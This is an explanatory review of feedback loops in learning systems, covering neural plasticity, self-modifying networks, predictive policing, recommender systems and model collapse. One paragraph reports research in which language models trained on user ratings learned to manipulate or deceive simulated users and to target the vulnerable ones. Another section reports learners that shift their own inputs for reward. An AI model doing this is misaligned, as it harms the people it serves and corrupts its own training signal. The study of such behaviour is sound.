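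The two exponential rates in the solution add up to 1/τ_w − 1/τ_c, and their product is positive. Deviations therefore die away only if the sum is negative, that is, if τ_c is shorter than τ_w. When Zenke and colleagues simulated this neuron with an averaging time about 11% too long, its activity oscillated unstably.

Measurements suggest that the brain violates this condition by a wide margin. Experimenters can induce Hebbian changes in seconds to minutes, but most known forms of homeostatic plasticity take hours or days. Zenke and colleagues call this mismatch a temporal paradox, and note that modellers have typically had to make homeostasis orders of magnitude faster than in experiments to keep their networks stable.

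The most direct test is a simulation of 25,000 spiking neurons by Zenke, Hennequin and Gerstner (2013), in *Synaptic Plasticity in Neural Networks Needs Homeostasis with a Fast Rate Detector*. They gave the neurons a learning rule fitted to experimental data, varied the averaging time in steps of one second, and ran each network for up to 24 simulated hours. When the averaging time exceeded a sharp limit, somewhere between seconds and minutes, firing rates exploded. Just below the limit, the network was stable, but a modest disturbance could still set off runaway growth. With a very short averaging time, the network tended to fall silent. Zenke and Gerstner think the published limit could be wrong by a factor of 5 or 10, since it depends on details such as the background firing rate, but probably not by a factor of 100. Even if it were off by a factor of 10, most known homeostatic processes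 would be too slow.

One possible explanation is that Hebbian change may be slower in a living brain than in the tissue slices used to measure it. This is plausible for parts of the cortex that change over days, but less so for the hippocampus, which has to record new events quickly. The other is that the brain has faster stabilizers that the models leave out. Inhibitory neurons could provide one, and *Presynaptic inhibition rapidly stabilises recurrent excitation in the face of plasticity* proposes a version in which inhibition acts on the sending side of a connection. Chemical signals could provide another. Nitric oxide, for example, spreads quickly through tissue and decays within tens of seconds. Zenke and colleagues also describe a simulated network that stays stable with two fast processes added to its Hebbian rule, one of which adjusts a neuron's unstimulated connections. The simulation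 shows that fast stabilizers would be enough, but it doesn't show which ones the brain uses.

### Homeostasis that causes oscillation

A stabilizing mechanism can itself cause instability if it acts too fast. Harnack, Pelko and colleagues (2015), in *Stability of Neuronal Networks with Homeostatic Regulation*, modelled neurons with fixed connections and adjustable firing thresholds. A neuron's threshold rises while its average activity is above target and falls while that average is below. The time constant τ₃ sets how slowly the threshold changes. For a single neuron that responds within about 10 milliseconds and averages its activity over 50, the regulation is stable for any τ₃ above about 8 milliseconds.

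Connecting the neurons so that they excite one another raises this minimum. In the model, the recurrence measures how strongly activity feeds back through the network. Without homeostasis, the network is stable as long as the recurrence is below 1. Applying the usual stability test to the model's equations gives a minimum τ₃ of 125 milliseconds at a recurrence of 0.8, and 800 milliseconds at 0.95. Harnack and colleagues set τ₃ to 500 milliseconds. Their simulated network swung up and down at a recurrence of 0.8 and oscillated without end at 0.95, although it was stable at both values with homeostasis switched off.

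Strong recurrence makes activity fade more slowly, so corrections build up before they take effect. Activity fades over about 200 milliseconds when the recurrence strength is 0.95, compared with 10 milliseconds in an isolated neuron. Adding stages to the control loop makes this buildup worse, even though each stage slows the overall response.

The lower and upper limits on the speed of homeostasis can be close together. In a network designed to retain a trace of its input for about a second, Harnack and colleagues got a nearly undistorted response with a homeostatic time constant (τ₃) of 420 seconds, while at 7 seconds the network was stable but its response oscillated. However, 420 seconds may already be too slow to control Hebbian growth. The two limits come from different models, so subtracting one from the other does not give the safe range.

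Lowering the feedback gain, or the strength of the correction, can also prevent oscillation. In *Global and local synaptic regulation determine the stability of homeostatic plasticity*, Aljaberi, Bellotti and colleagues (2021) modelled a neuron that makes proteins in its cell body and transports them along its branches. They proved that a neuron of any shape settles if the gain is low enough. In their simulations, raising the gain first made the neuron settle faster and then made it oscillate.

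A network that is stable near its target activity may not recover from a large disturbance. *Homeostatic control of synaptic rewiring in recurrent networks* describes a simulated network that grows and removes connections to keep its activity steady. After unusually strong and prolonged stimulation, it formed new connections so quickly that its firing rates rose uncontrollably. It then cut so many connections that the stimulated neurons went silent, and the cycle started again.

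Some positive feedback is useful, however, because it can preserve a memory. *Training and spontaneous reinforcement of neuronal assemblies by spike timing* (Ocker and Doiron, 2016) simulates 1,500 excitatory and 300 inhibitory neurons. The average strength of a set of connections tends to increase when it is above a threshold and decrease when it is below. Training pushes connections within a group of neurons above the threshold. Afterwards, the group's spontaneous activity keeps reinforcing them without the training input, a form of lock-in at the scale of a circuit. Adjustable inhibition holds the firing rates near their target, so the pattern of connections can reinforce itself without activity growing uncontrollably.

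### Closing the loop through a body

When a network that changes its own weights controls a body, its output changes its next input, which changes its weights, which change its next output. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning through Evolving Self-Modifying Neural Networks* (Schmidgall, 2020) tested such a loop with a simulated four-legged robot. At the start of each run, the simulator disabled one randomly chosen leg. The network received 111 numbers describing the robot's joints and the forces on it, and controlled the torque at twelve joints. Its task was to move as fast as possible, so it had to find a way of walking that suited the remaining legs.

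Each connection has a fixed part w and a changeable part H:

$$x_t = \phi\big((w + \alpha H_t)\,x_{t-1}\big)$$

$$H_{t+1} = H_t + M(x_t)\,x_{t-1}\,x_t$$

Here x_{t−1} and x_t are the activities of the neurons at the two ends of the connection, φ is a nonlinear function, and α sets how much H matters. The second equation is Hebb's rule with a *gate*, M, which a small network computes from the current activity. If M is near zero, H barely changes. If M is negative, joint activity weakens the connection instead of strengthening it. The network can therefore adjust the size and direction of its own learning as it runs. The program keeps H between −1 and 1 as a further safeguard.

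An evolutionary procedure chose w, α and the gate before testing. It made many copies of the network with small random changes, let each control the robot for a full run, and shifted the parameters towards the changes that scored well. Schmidgall compared the result with an evolved network that had no changeable part, and with versions of both networks trained by proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method. The evolved self-modifying network had the best average performance over 100 test runs and five trained models per method. It trained in about 215 minutes, compared with 969 for the self-modifying network trained by proximal policy optimization.

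This is evidence that a network can usefully change its weights while its own actions change its input. It is weaker evidence about stability, because the limit on H prevents unlimited growth whatever the gate does. Freezing H partway through a run, or removing the limit, would help separate the effects of learning, the gate and the limit, but the reported comparison covers only complete networks.

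### A matrix that writes its own updates

In Schmidgall's network, the gate and the fixed weights do not change during a run. In *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) made almost everything changeable. They took an existing design, in which a slow network, fixed after training, writes the weights of a fast one, and merged the two into a single matrix W that computes its own updates.

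At each step, the matrix receives an input x and produces four things:

$$y_t,\; k_t,\; q_t,\; \beta_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(x_t)$$

Here y is the ordinary output. The key k identifies which of the matrix's responses to change, the query q identifies a response to copy, and β sets the learning rate. The function φ turns its input into positive numbers that add up to 1. The matrix next processes the key and the query to get its current response to each:

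$$\bar v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(k_t) \qquad\qquad v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(q_t)$$

Finally, it changes itself so that its response to the key moves towards its response to the query:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t - \bar v_t)\otimes\phi(k_t)$$

σ keeps the learning rate between 0 and 1, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, giving a matrix of the same shape as W. In practice, each of the four parts of W has its own learning rate. Ordinary training sets only the starting weights of W. After that, all of W changes, including the parts that produce keys, queries and learning rates, and only the update formula stays fixed.

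Unlike Hebb's rule, this formula has a built-in brake, because the change is proportional to the remaining gap between v and v̄. After an update, the response to the same key is

$$\bar v_t + \sigma(\beta_t)\,\lVert\phi(k_t)\rVert^2\,(v_t - \bar v_t)$$

Since the entries of φ(k) are positive and add up to 1, its squared length ‖φ(k)‖² is at most 1. The response therefore moves toward v but never past it. Without φ, a long key could make each correction overshoot by more than the last. Irie and colleagues describe this normalization as crucial for stability.

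It doesn't guarantee stability, though, because the target comes from the same matrix and can move too. For example, suppose one row of W is (1, 0), φ(k) is (0.7, 0.3), φ(q) is (1, 0), and the learning rate is 0.5. The row's response to the key is 0.7 and the target is 1, so the update changes the row to (1.105, 0.045). The response rises to 0.787, but the target rises to 1.105, so the gap grows by 6%. If the matrix kept producing the same key and query, the gap would keep growing at that rate. Training makes this less likely by favouring starting weights that lead to good answers, but it can only penalize instability that appears within the training sequences.

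Irie and colleagues tested the matrix on image classification, giving it a few labelled examples of each of five classes and then a new image to classify. It did about as well as the design with separate slow and fast weights, scoring 61.4% against 62.7%, for example, with five everyday photographs per class. When they switched datasets partway through a sequence, from handwritten characters to photographs, the self-modifying matrix did slightly better, scoring 53.3% on the photographs against 50.4%. The ability to change how it learns therefore helped most when the task changed. But the network's answers had no effect on which image came next, so these tests don't show how it behaves when it can alter its own input.

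### A language model that writes its own training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let a language model influence its own weights by writing text. In their system, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a *self-edit*. A program then trains the model further on this text, or fine-tunes it, by adjusting a small set of added weights. The aim is for the model to answer questions about the passage later without seeing it.

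The model also learns to write better self-edits. In each round, it writes five for each of 50 passages. The program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each self-edit, tests the copies with questions about the passage, and picks the self-edit that helped most. The original model then trains on the winning self-edits, which makes it more likely to write similar ones. This is another feedback loop, because changing the model's weights can change which self-edits help it. Zweiger and colleagues therefore measured the benefit on the current model. They found two common reinforcement learning methods unstable here, so they used this simpler procedure.

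They ran two rounds with a seven-billion-parameter model. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without access to the passage, after learning either one passage or 200 together.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's implications, before practice | 39.7 | 41.0 |
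| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Practice at writing self-edits produced about half of the total gain on a single passage. The gains levelled off quickly with further rounds.

The second test used puzzles from ARC, a set of problems that require inferring a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The self-edit specified how to transform the examples into more training data, as well as the learning rate and the number of training passes. A small model solved none of the puzzles without changing its weights. Its self-edits led to a correct answer 20% of the time before practice (8 of 40) and 72.5% after (29 of 40), but the test covered only eight puzzles, with five self-edits each. Zweiger and colleagues had also picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right training settings, and it solved all of them with settings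 designed by people.

In both tests, correct answers from outside the model determined which self-edits it learned from. This limits how far the loop can drift, but it also restricts SEAL to material that comes with questions. Zweiger and colleagues suggest letting the model write its own questions, but if the model misunderstands the passage, the error could affect both the self-edit and its test.

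### Forgetting, decay and replay

The weight changes in these tests were mostly isolated from one another. When Zweiger and colleagues instead applied self-edits one after another, the model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse completely. SEAL had no mechanism to protect what the model had already learned.

The simplest protection is to discard each update once a task is over. This is common in *test-time training*, which adapts a model's weights to its current input. Discarding updates prevents both harmful and useful changes from accumulating.

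Stronger decay puts a tighter limit on how much the weights can change, but it also makes the network forget faster. If every weight loses a fraction δ of its accumulated change per step, and each new update is no larger than u, the accumulated change can never exceed u/δ. With δ = 0.01, the limit is 100 times the largest update, and half of any update is gone after about 69 steps. A gate can ease this tradeoff by allowing large updates only when there is something worth learning, but it has to detect those occasions correctly.

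*Replay* protects old knowledge more selectively by mixing earlier material into the new training. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), Marek, Cho and colleagues showed that a language model can generate this material itself. They trained a small model on four tasks in turn: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits, and a variant of addition. With ordinary training, the model completely lost each old skill as it learned new ones. It forgot nothing in a second run, in which they saved a frozen copy of the model before each new task and trained on the copy's examples of earlier tasks alongside the new material.

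The method also worked with a one-billion-parameter model learning Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Marek and colleagues penalized the model for changing its predictions on text it had generated beforehand. This nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty is a form of negative feedback because it pulls the model back towards its earlier predictions. It therefore preserves mistakes as well as knowledge. The method differs from training each new model only on the previous model's output, because the model still gets new data from outside.

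Replay worked less well when the model had little room left to learn. Marek and colleagues trained a six-million-parameter model on 17,000 words or word fragments per parameter, then taught it more Spanish. It could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same design with much less previous training could learn the Spanish without this loss. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting but required proportionally more training steps, while replay allowed fast learning with little forgetting. Because people chose the new data, these experiments do not show whether replay would protect a model that keeps choosing its own updates.

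## Learners that decide which data they will see

Many deployed learners influence which data they collect. A bank that lends according to a model finds out whether applicants repay only if the model approved them, and an employer sees how people perform only if it hired them. In such a *selection loop*, predictions determine which outcomes the system observes, and only those outcomes update the predictions. Unlike performative prediction, where people react to the model, a selection loop can go wrong even if nobody reacts. The rejected applicants may be good borrowers, but the bank never collects the evidence that would show this.

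### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. One such program, PredPol, assumes that crimes have aftershocks, as earthquakes do, so each recorded incident temporarily raises the predicted crime rate in its area. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn of coloured balls.

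Red balls stand for recorded incidents in district A and black balls for those in district B. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, send their only officer to that district, and put the ball back. If the officer finds an incident, they add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore the chance that A gets the next patrol.

Suppose first that an officer has a 10% chance of finding an incident in either district. If 60% of the balls are red, district A gets 60% of the visits and, on average, 60% of the new records, so its share tends to stay at 60%. The loop gain is 1, and nothing pulls the share back towards half. Chance moves the share a lot early on, when there are few balls, and less as the urn fills. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Because of this lock-in, a city that starts with unequal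 records can keep patrolling unequally even if crime is the same everywhere.

Now suppose the chance is 11% in A and 10% in B. Patrols in proportion to crime would give A 11 visits out of 21, or 52.4%. But if A's current share is p, its expected share of new records is

$$\frac{0.11\,p}{0.11\,p+0.10\,(1-p)}$$

This is greater than p whenever p is between 0 and 1. It is 52.4% when p is 50% and 90.8% when p is 90%. Ensign and colleagues proved that A's share approaches 100% with probability 1.

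A's share can approach 100% extremely slowly, though. Ignoring chance, A's records grow as the 1.1th power of B's. If the two districts start with equal records, A's share is only about two thirds after B's records have grown a thousandfold, and reaches 90% after they have grown 3.5-billion-fold. With rates this close, early luck and old records affect the shares much more over any realistic period than the difference in crime does.

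Larger differences between regions and faster discarding of old data speed up the process. Ensign and colleagues simulated two regions of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 recorded past incidents and an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents per day. To imitate software that trains on recent data, they gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing per round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the first region's share approached 100%, although it had only 56.7% of the crime. Discarding old records favors the leading region because the total number of records stops growing, so new finds never lose their influence. The first region also came to dominate when the researchers paired it with a region that had only seven recorded incidents but an estimated 2.36 per day.

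### Discounting the expected finds

Ensign and colleagues' correction adds one step. When the officer finds an incident, the police draw a second ball and add the new record only if the second ball is the other colour. An incident in A therefore counts with probability 1 − p, and one in B with probability p. If λ is the chance of finding an incident on a visit, the expected number of new records per day is

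$$\text{A: } p\,\lambda_A\,(1-p)\qquad\qquad \text{B: } (1-p)\,\lambda_B\,p$$

Both expressions contain p(1 − p), so their ratio is λ_A/λ_B however the patrols have been divided. For example, if A gets 90% of 1,000 visits, the officer finds about 99 incidents there and 10 in B. After the correction, about 9.9 and 9 remain, which is the true ratio of 11 to 10. A's share of the urn then settles at 52.4%.

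In that example the correction throws away about 83% of the records. The alternative is to keep every record and weight it by the inverse of the district's patrol rate, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely to be sampled than others. But a single find in a rarely visited district then has a large effect on the estimate.

Residents' reports also weaken the loop, because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. If accurate reports get half the weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula puts A's share at 53.6% in the 11-to-10 example, instead of 100%. For the two Oakland regions, it gives 59.9%, compared with the correct 56.7%. The remaining error is this small only if the reports are accurate, and reporting varies by area and type of crime.

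The correction changes only the software's input data, so a city could apply it without access to the program's code. Ensign and colleagues tested PredPol in 300 one-year simulations of crime. The uncorrected predictions varied wildly from run to run, while the corrected ones fluctuated around the right ratio. Both versions assumed that officers find crime equally easily everywhere. If officers notice half as large a share of the crime in one district as they do elsewhere, the corrected records will converge on the crime they find rather than the crime that occurs.

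### Recommenders and runaway interests

Crime rates stay fixed in the urn model, but a recommender may change its users' interests as well as the data it collects about them. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's interest in an item a at time t by a number μ_t(a), which is positive if the user likes the item and negative otherwise. An item can also be a whole category, such as cookery videos. In their simulation, the recommender shows a few items at each step, and the user clicks on each with probability

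$$\phi(\mu)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu}}$$

Interest in the item then rises by δ if the user clicks and falls by δ if the user ignores it, so the average change per showing is δ(2φ(μ) − 1). A user with an interest of 1 clicks 73% of the time, and their interest grows by 0.46δ on average. At an interest of 3, the user clicks 95% of the time, and interest grows by 0.91δ on average. Below zero, the user mostly ignores the item, and interest tends to fall further. When δ is positive, this is positive feedback with a tipping point at zero.

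Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests *strongly degenerate* if their distance from the starting point grows beyond every limit and stays there:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\lVert\mu_t-\mu_0\rVert=\infty$$

*Weak* degeneracy requires only that the distance exceed every limit at some time, even if it shrinks again in between. Interest can be weakly degenerate even when δ is negative, as for a song that grows tiresome with each play and appealing again after a break. The feedback is then negative, but a long enough run of chance events will eventually carry the interest past any limit. Jiang and colleagues say that interest in every item runs away in their simulation, but about half of their items have a negative δ and do not meet the conditions of their theorem for strong degeneracy.

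A more accurate model can make interests degenerate faster. A perfectly accurate recommender shows the items the user likes most, and the user clicks on them, which makes them even more likely to be the favourites next time. An inaccurate one spreads its recommendations more widely, so each item gets less reinforcement. In the simulation, the recommender chose five of 100 items at each step. A random recommender shows any given item 5% of the time, while the accurate one eventually shows the same five every time. If all the items were equally reinforcing, then under the paper's formulas interests would drift about 4.5 times as fast with the accurate recommender (√(100/5)).

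Exploration, or showing items that do not currently look best, usually slows the drift. But adding a little random error to the accurate recommender sped up the drift. The user's initial favourites did not necessarily have the largest δ, and the errors helped items with a larger δ reach the top. Larger errors slowed the drift, and it was slowest when recommendations were purely random.

Even random recommendations can't stop the drift if the pool of items is finite, because at least one item must be shown infinitely often. If new items keep arriving at a steady rate, the recommender can limit how many times it shows each one. Jiang and colleagues tested this with Thompson sampling, a method that estimates a plausible click rate for each item and adds randomness where the evidence is thin. The drift stopped when five new items arrived per step. A method that always tried new items first needed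 fewer arrivals, while the perfectly accurate recommender kept showing the same items however many new ones arrived. A growing catalogue may not help in practice if the drift depends on the category rather than the individual item, because each new cookery video still adds to the user's exposure to cookery.

### Experiments on real platforms

These users were simulated, as were those in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), which found that individuals' consumption became less diverse over time with every recommender and dataset it tested. Experiments with real users have had more mixed results.

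*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) studied 8.56 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released. The improvements moved recommendations away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly towards moderately popular ones. A standard index of concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays, and subscribers watched 1.2% more distinct titles.

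Better recommendations therefore went with slightly more variety. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix, explain that a recommender with too little data about a title recommends popular ones instead, and these generate the most data. A better model needs less data to find an audience for less popular titles, which weakens this selection loop. The result does not refute Jiang and colleagues, because both groups had personalised recommendations and the experiment measured what people watched, not how their interests changed.

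A campaign against late-night viewing provides more direct evidence of a selection loop. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) describe a short-video platform that promoted videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed by ranking the videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for weeks after the campaign.

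Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users who would have liked them, so it had never learned of their interest, as with crime in a district without patrols. The campaign forced the recommender to explore, and the recommender kept suggesting related videos afterwards. Random assignment shows that the campaign caused the extra viewing. The evidence that this viewing continued because of what the recommender learned, and not because users' habits had changed, is less direct. It comes from logs of what the platform showed and how users responded.

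*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) examined how recommendations and viewing affect each other. For two weeks of a month-long experiment with 2,142 frequent users, a browser extension played news videos in a hidden tab for some of them. This added news to their viewing history without their watching it. YouTube then recommended more news, and they watched more of it, even after the extension stopped. Recommendations affected viewing more strongly than viewing affected later recommendations. For other users, a banner about the benefits of news had no observable effect.

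In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved an index of attitudes on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction and led them to follow more conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on users who already had it, perhaps because they kept following the accounts it had introduced them to. This suggests lock-in, in which the algorithm's effects persist after it is switched off, but Gauthier and colleagues note that people who choose a chronological feed may react differently to the algorithm.

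Neither switch affected users' party allegiance or their hostility to the other party. Yu and colleagues also found no effect of the extra news on political attitudes. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested deliberately one-sided recommendations in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants and found little effect on their views. Participants used an imitation of YouTube for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments provide little evidence about a loop that takes months.

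Users' own choices can also influence what they watch more than the recommender does. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes Manoel Ribeiro, co-author of an audit of the site, who said that someone following its recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they normally do. In these experiments, the feedback loops changed what people watched more clearly than what they believed. None of the experiments recorded runaway growth, though they were too short to rule out slow change over years.

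### When a learner gains by changing its inputs

A recommender might change its users as a side effect of its recommendations, or because its training rewards it for doing so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender could improve its accuracy by driving away the readers whose clicks are hardest to predict. Such shifts can also be good, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes.

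A learner has an incentive to cause a shift whenever the shift would improve its score, but training may not teach it to pursue that incentive. A recommender trained only to predict the next click is not rewarded for making its users more predictable next month. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive *hidden* if the learner would not learn to pursue it even with unlimited capacity and training.

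They built small environments, which they call unit tests, to check whether an incentive stays hidden. In one of them, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current and previous choices:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects loses 0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should defect. An agent that cooperates fails the test, because it gives up immediate reward for better future inputs. Agents trained with an ordinary reinforcement learning method almost always passed.

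Krueger and colleagues then added *meta-learning*, in which an outer procedure adjusts how the learners learn. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including their weights, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The reward stayed the same, but the learners now often cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals between replacements.

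The two levels of training make different comparisons. The ordinary learner compares two actions after the same previous choice, and defecting looks better. The outer procedure compares whole agents, each of which is in a situation that it helped to create. If an agent cooperates with probability c at every step, its average reward is

$$c-\tfrac{1}{2}c-\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{1}{2}(c-1)$$

The first term is the benefit of having cooperated before, and the second is the cost of cooperating now. The total rises with c, so copying the best agents spreads cooperation. This works even if the outer procedure evaluates only one step, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step.

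A learner can fail even without meta-learning. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, and the agent still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Since it usually repeated its last choice, it mostly received the rewards for cooperating after cooperation and for defecting after defection, which hid the immediate advantage of defecting. Making a learner ignore future rewards is therefore not enough if its data mix the effects of its present and past actions.

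In a second test, the learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so guessing zero for both was best for the current round. But guessing above 0.5 for the second number removed the randomness from the first in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 added about 0.25 to the current round's average squared error but removed the first number's variance from the next round's error. Ordinary training kept the guesses near zero, while population-based training often pushed the second guess above 0.5.

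Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*. They make as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so cooperating no longer improves a learner's score relative to its rivals. In the unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to its level under ordinary training, although learners in a population of ten still cooperated up to 20% of the time when replacements happened at every step.

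Context swapping didn't work well in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed both readers' interests and which readers came back. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also changed the readers faster. At accuracies above 60%, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Context swapping can remove only the reward for changing readers, and in this simulation any recommendation changed them, whether or not the recommender benefited.

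Language models trained on user ratings have a related incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them for better ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else, so an average over all users could miss the problem. The experiment shows that a model can learn to influence its own training signal, but not how often this happens with real users or whether the manipulation changes what they ask for later.

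### Detecting a loop with random decisions

If football takes up a growing share of a video service's views, its logs alone can't show whether the recommender encouraged it or the World Cup started. Replaying old data has a similar problem. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) notes that AI companies test new language models on conversations recorded with earlier ones. A small change in a user's prompt can change the model's answer, which can change the next prompt, but the recorded user can't react to the new answer.

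Making a small share of decisions at random solves part of the problem. In the urn example, suppose the police choose the district by coin toss for 10% of patrols and estimate crime rates from those patrols alone. These estimates don't depend on the software's choices. If crime rises in both districts, the random patrols will find more of it in both. If crime appears to rise only in the district where the software sends most patrols, and the random patrols find no change there, the feedback loop is the likely cause.

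When the districts are similar, randomising some patrols barely reduces the number of incidents found. If patrols find incidents on 11% of visits to the first district and 10% of visits to the second, sending every patrol to the first finds 110 incidents per 1,000 visits, and randomising a tenth of them finds 109.5. Reliably distinguishing 11% from 10% takes about 15,000 random visits to each district, or 300,000 patrols in total if only a tenth are random. Large errors take far fewer visits to detect. If the records suggest that the first district has nine times as much crime as the second, a hundred random visits to the second would find about ten incidents instead of the one or so expected from the records.

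To measure how a recommender changes people, researchers have to assign users to recommenders at random. Suppose that during the World Cup, football's share of views rises from 20% to 30% among users of the normal recommender, and from 20% to 26% among a randomly selected group whose recommender no longer learns from their clicks. The World Cup affects both groups, so it can explain 6 points of the rise, and the other 4 come from the difference between the recommenders. Some of those 4 points may arise because the second recommender is out of date. Retraining it on clicks from a third group, which sees random videos, would keep it current without using its own users' clicks.

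The experiment must also keep the groups apart. If one model learns from everybody, the normal users' clicks affect what the comparison group sees, and the experiment underestimates the loop's effect. Training a separate model for each group avoids this, but gives each model less data. Users can still influence one another by sharing videos, which is harder to prevent.

The comparison group usually gets worse service. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair in which 95% of customers received the company's recommendations and the other 5% saw popular items. The recommendations led customers to search and click more and made them more likely to buy, so Wayfair lost some sales by running the comparison. At Netflix, the improved recommender increased viewing by only 0.37%, so withholding the improvements from the comparison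 group for 60 days reduced viewing very little. Detecting small effects requires very large groups, however. The number of days on which Netflix subscribers watched something rose by 0.21%. If the standard deviation of this number is as large as its average, detecting such a change reliably takes about 3.6 million people in each group.

To learn whether its model wrongly rejects good borrowers, a bank has to lend to some people who the model predicts will default, which can be expensive. It can reduce its losses by making these loans small, or by approving applicants at random only if they fall just below the approval threshold. The second option provides no evidence about the applicants whom the model rejects most confidently.

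## Models trained on data that models produced

A recommender influences its training data through people's clicks. A generative model, which produces text or images, influences the training data of later models more directly, because people post its outputs online and developers collect web pages for training. If each generation of models learns partly from the last one's outputs, errors can build up and lead to *model collapse*, a progressive loss of variety and accuracy.

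### The simplest case

Suppose a model has only two parameters, the mean and variance of a normal distribution (a bell curve), both estimated from n samples. The next model is fitted only to n new samples drawn from that curve.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. This is usually a little too low, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. If the true variance is v, the average squared distance from the true mean is v, and the expected squared gap between the two means is v/n. The expected estimate is the difference:

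$$\mathbb{E}[v_{t+1}] = v_t - \frac{v_t}{n} = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)v_t$$

With 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation. After 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias from the variance estimate, but Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, show that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. If the factor were equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, two generations with one of each would leave 75% of the variance. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, but grows enough in a few to keep the average constant. With 100 samples and 100 generations, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance under the unbiased estimate and about 13% under the maximum-likelihood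 estimate, which divides by n.

The mean also drifts. Each model copies the previous mean and adds a new sampling error, so old errors carry over in full (a loop gain of exactly 1). Under the maximum-likelihood estimate, the curve narrows to a spike, typically about one original standard deviation from the true mean.

Rare cases disappear first because narrowing a bell curve slightly removes most of its tails. In the original distribution, about 1 sample in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean doesn't change, only about 1 in 1.4 million lies that far from the mean.

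Rare words can vanish even faster. A word that makes up one in every 1,000 words of a text is missing from 37% of random 1,000-word samples. A model that learns from such a sample only by counting words will give the missing word a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it. If this loop runs long enough without new human text, a single word survives, which is lock-in like that in the urn model of police patrols. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes a result in which each word's chance of being the survivor equals its original share of the text.

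### Early experiments

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on language in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature in 2024. They fine-tuned Meta's 125-million-parameter model OPT-125m on Wikipedia articles, then had it write a continuation of every passage. They trained each later model on the continuations written by the one before it. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance declined only slightly.

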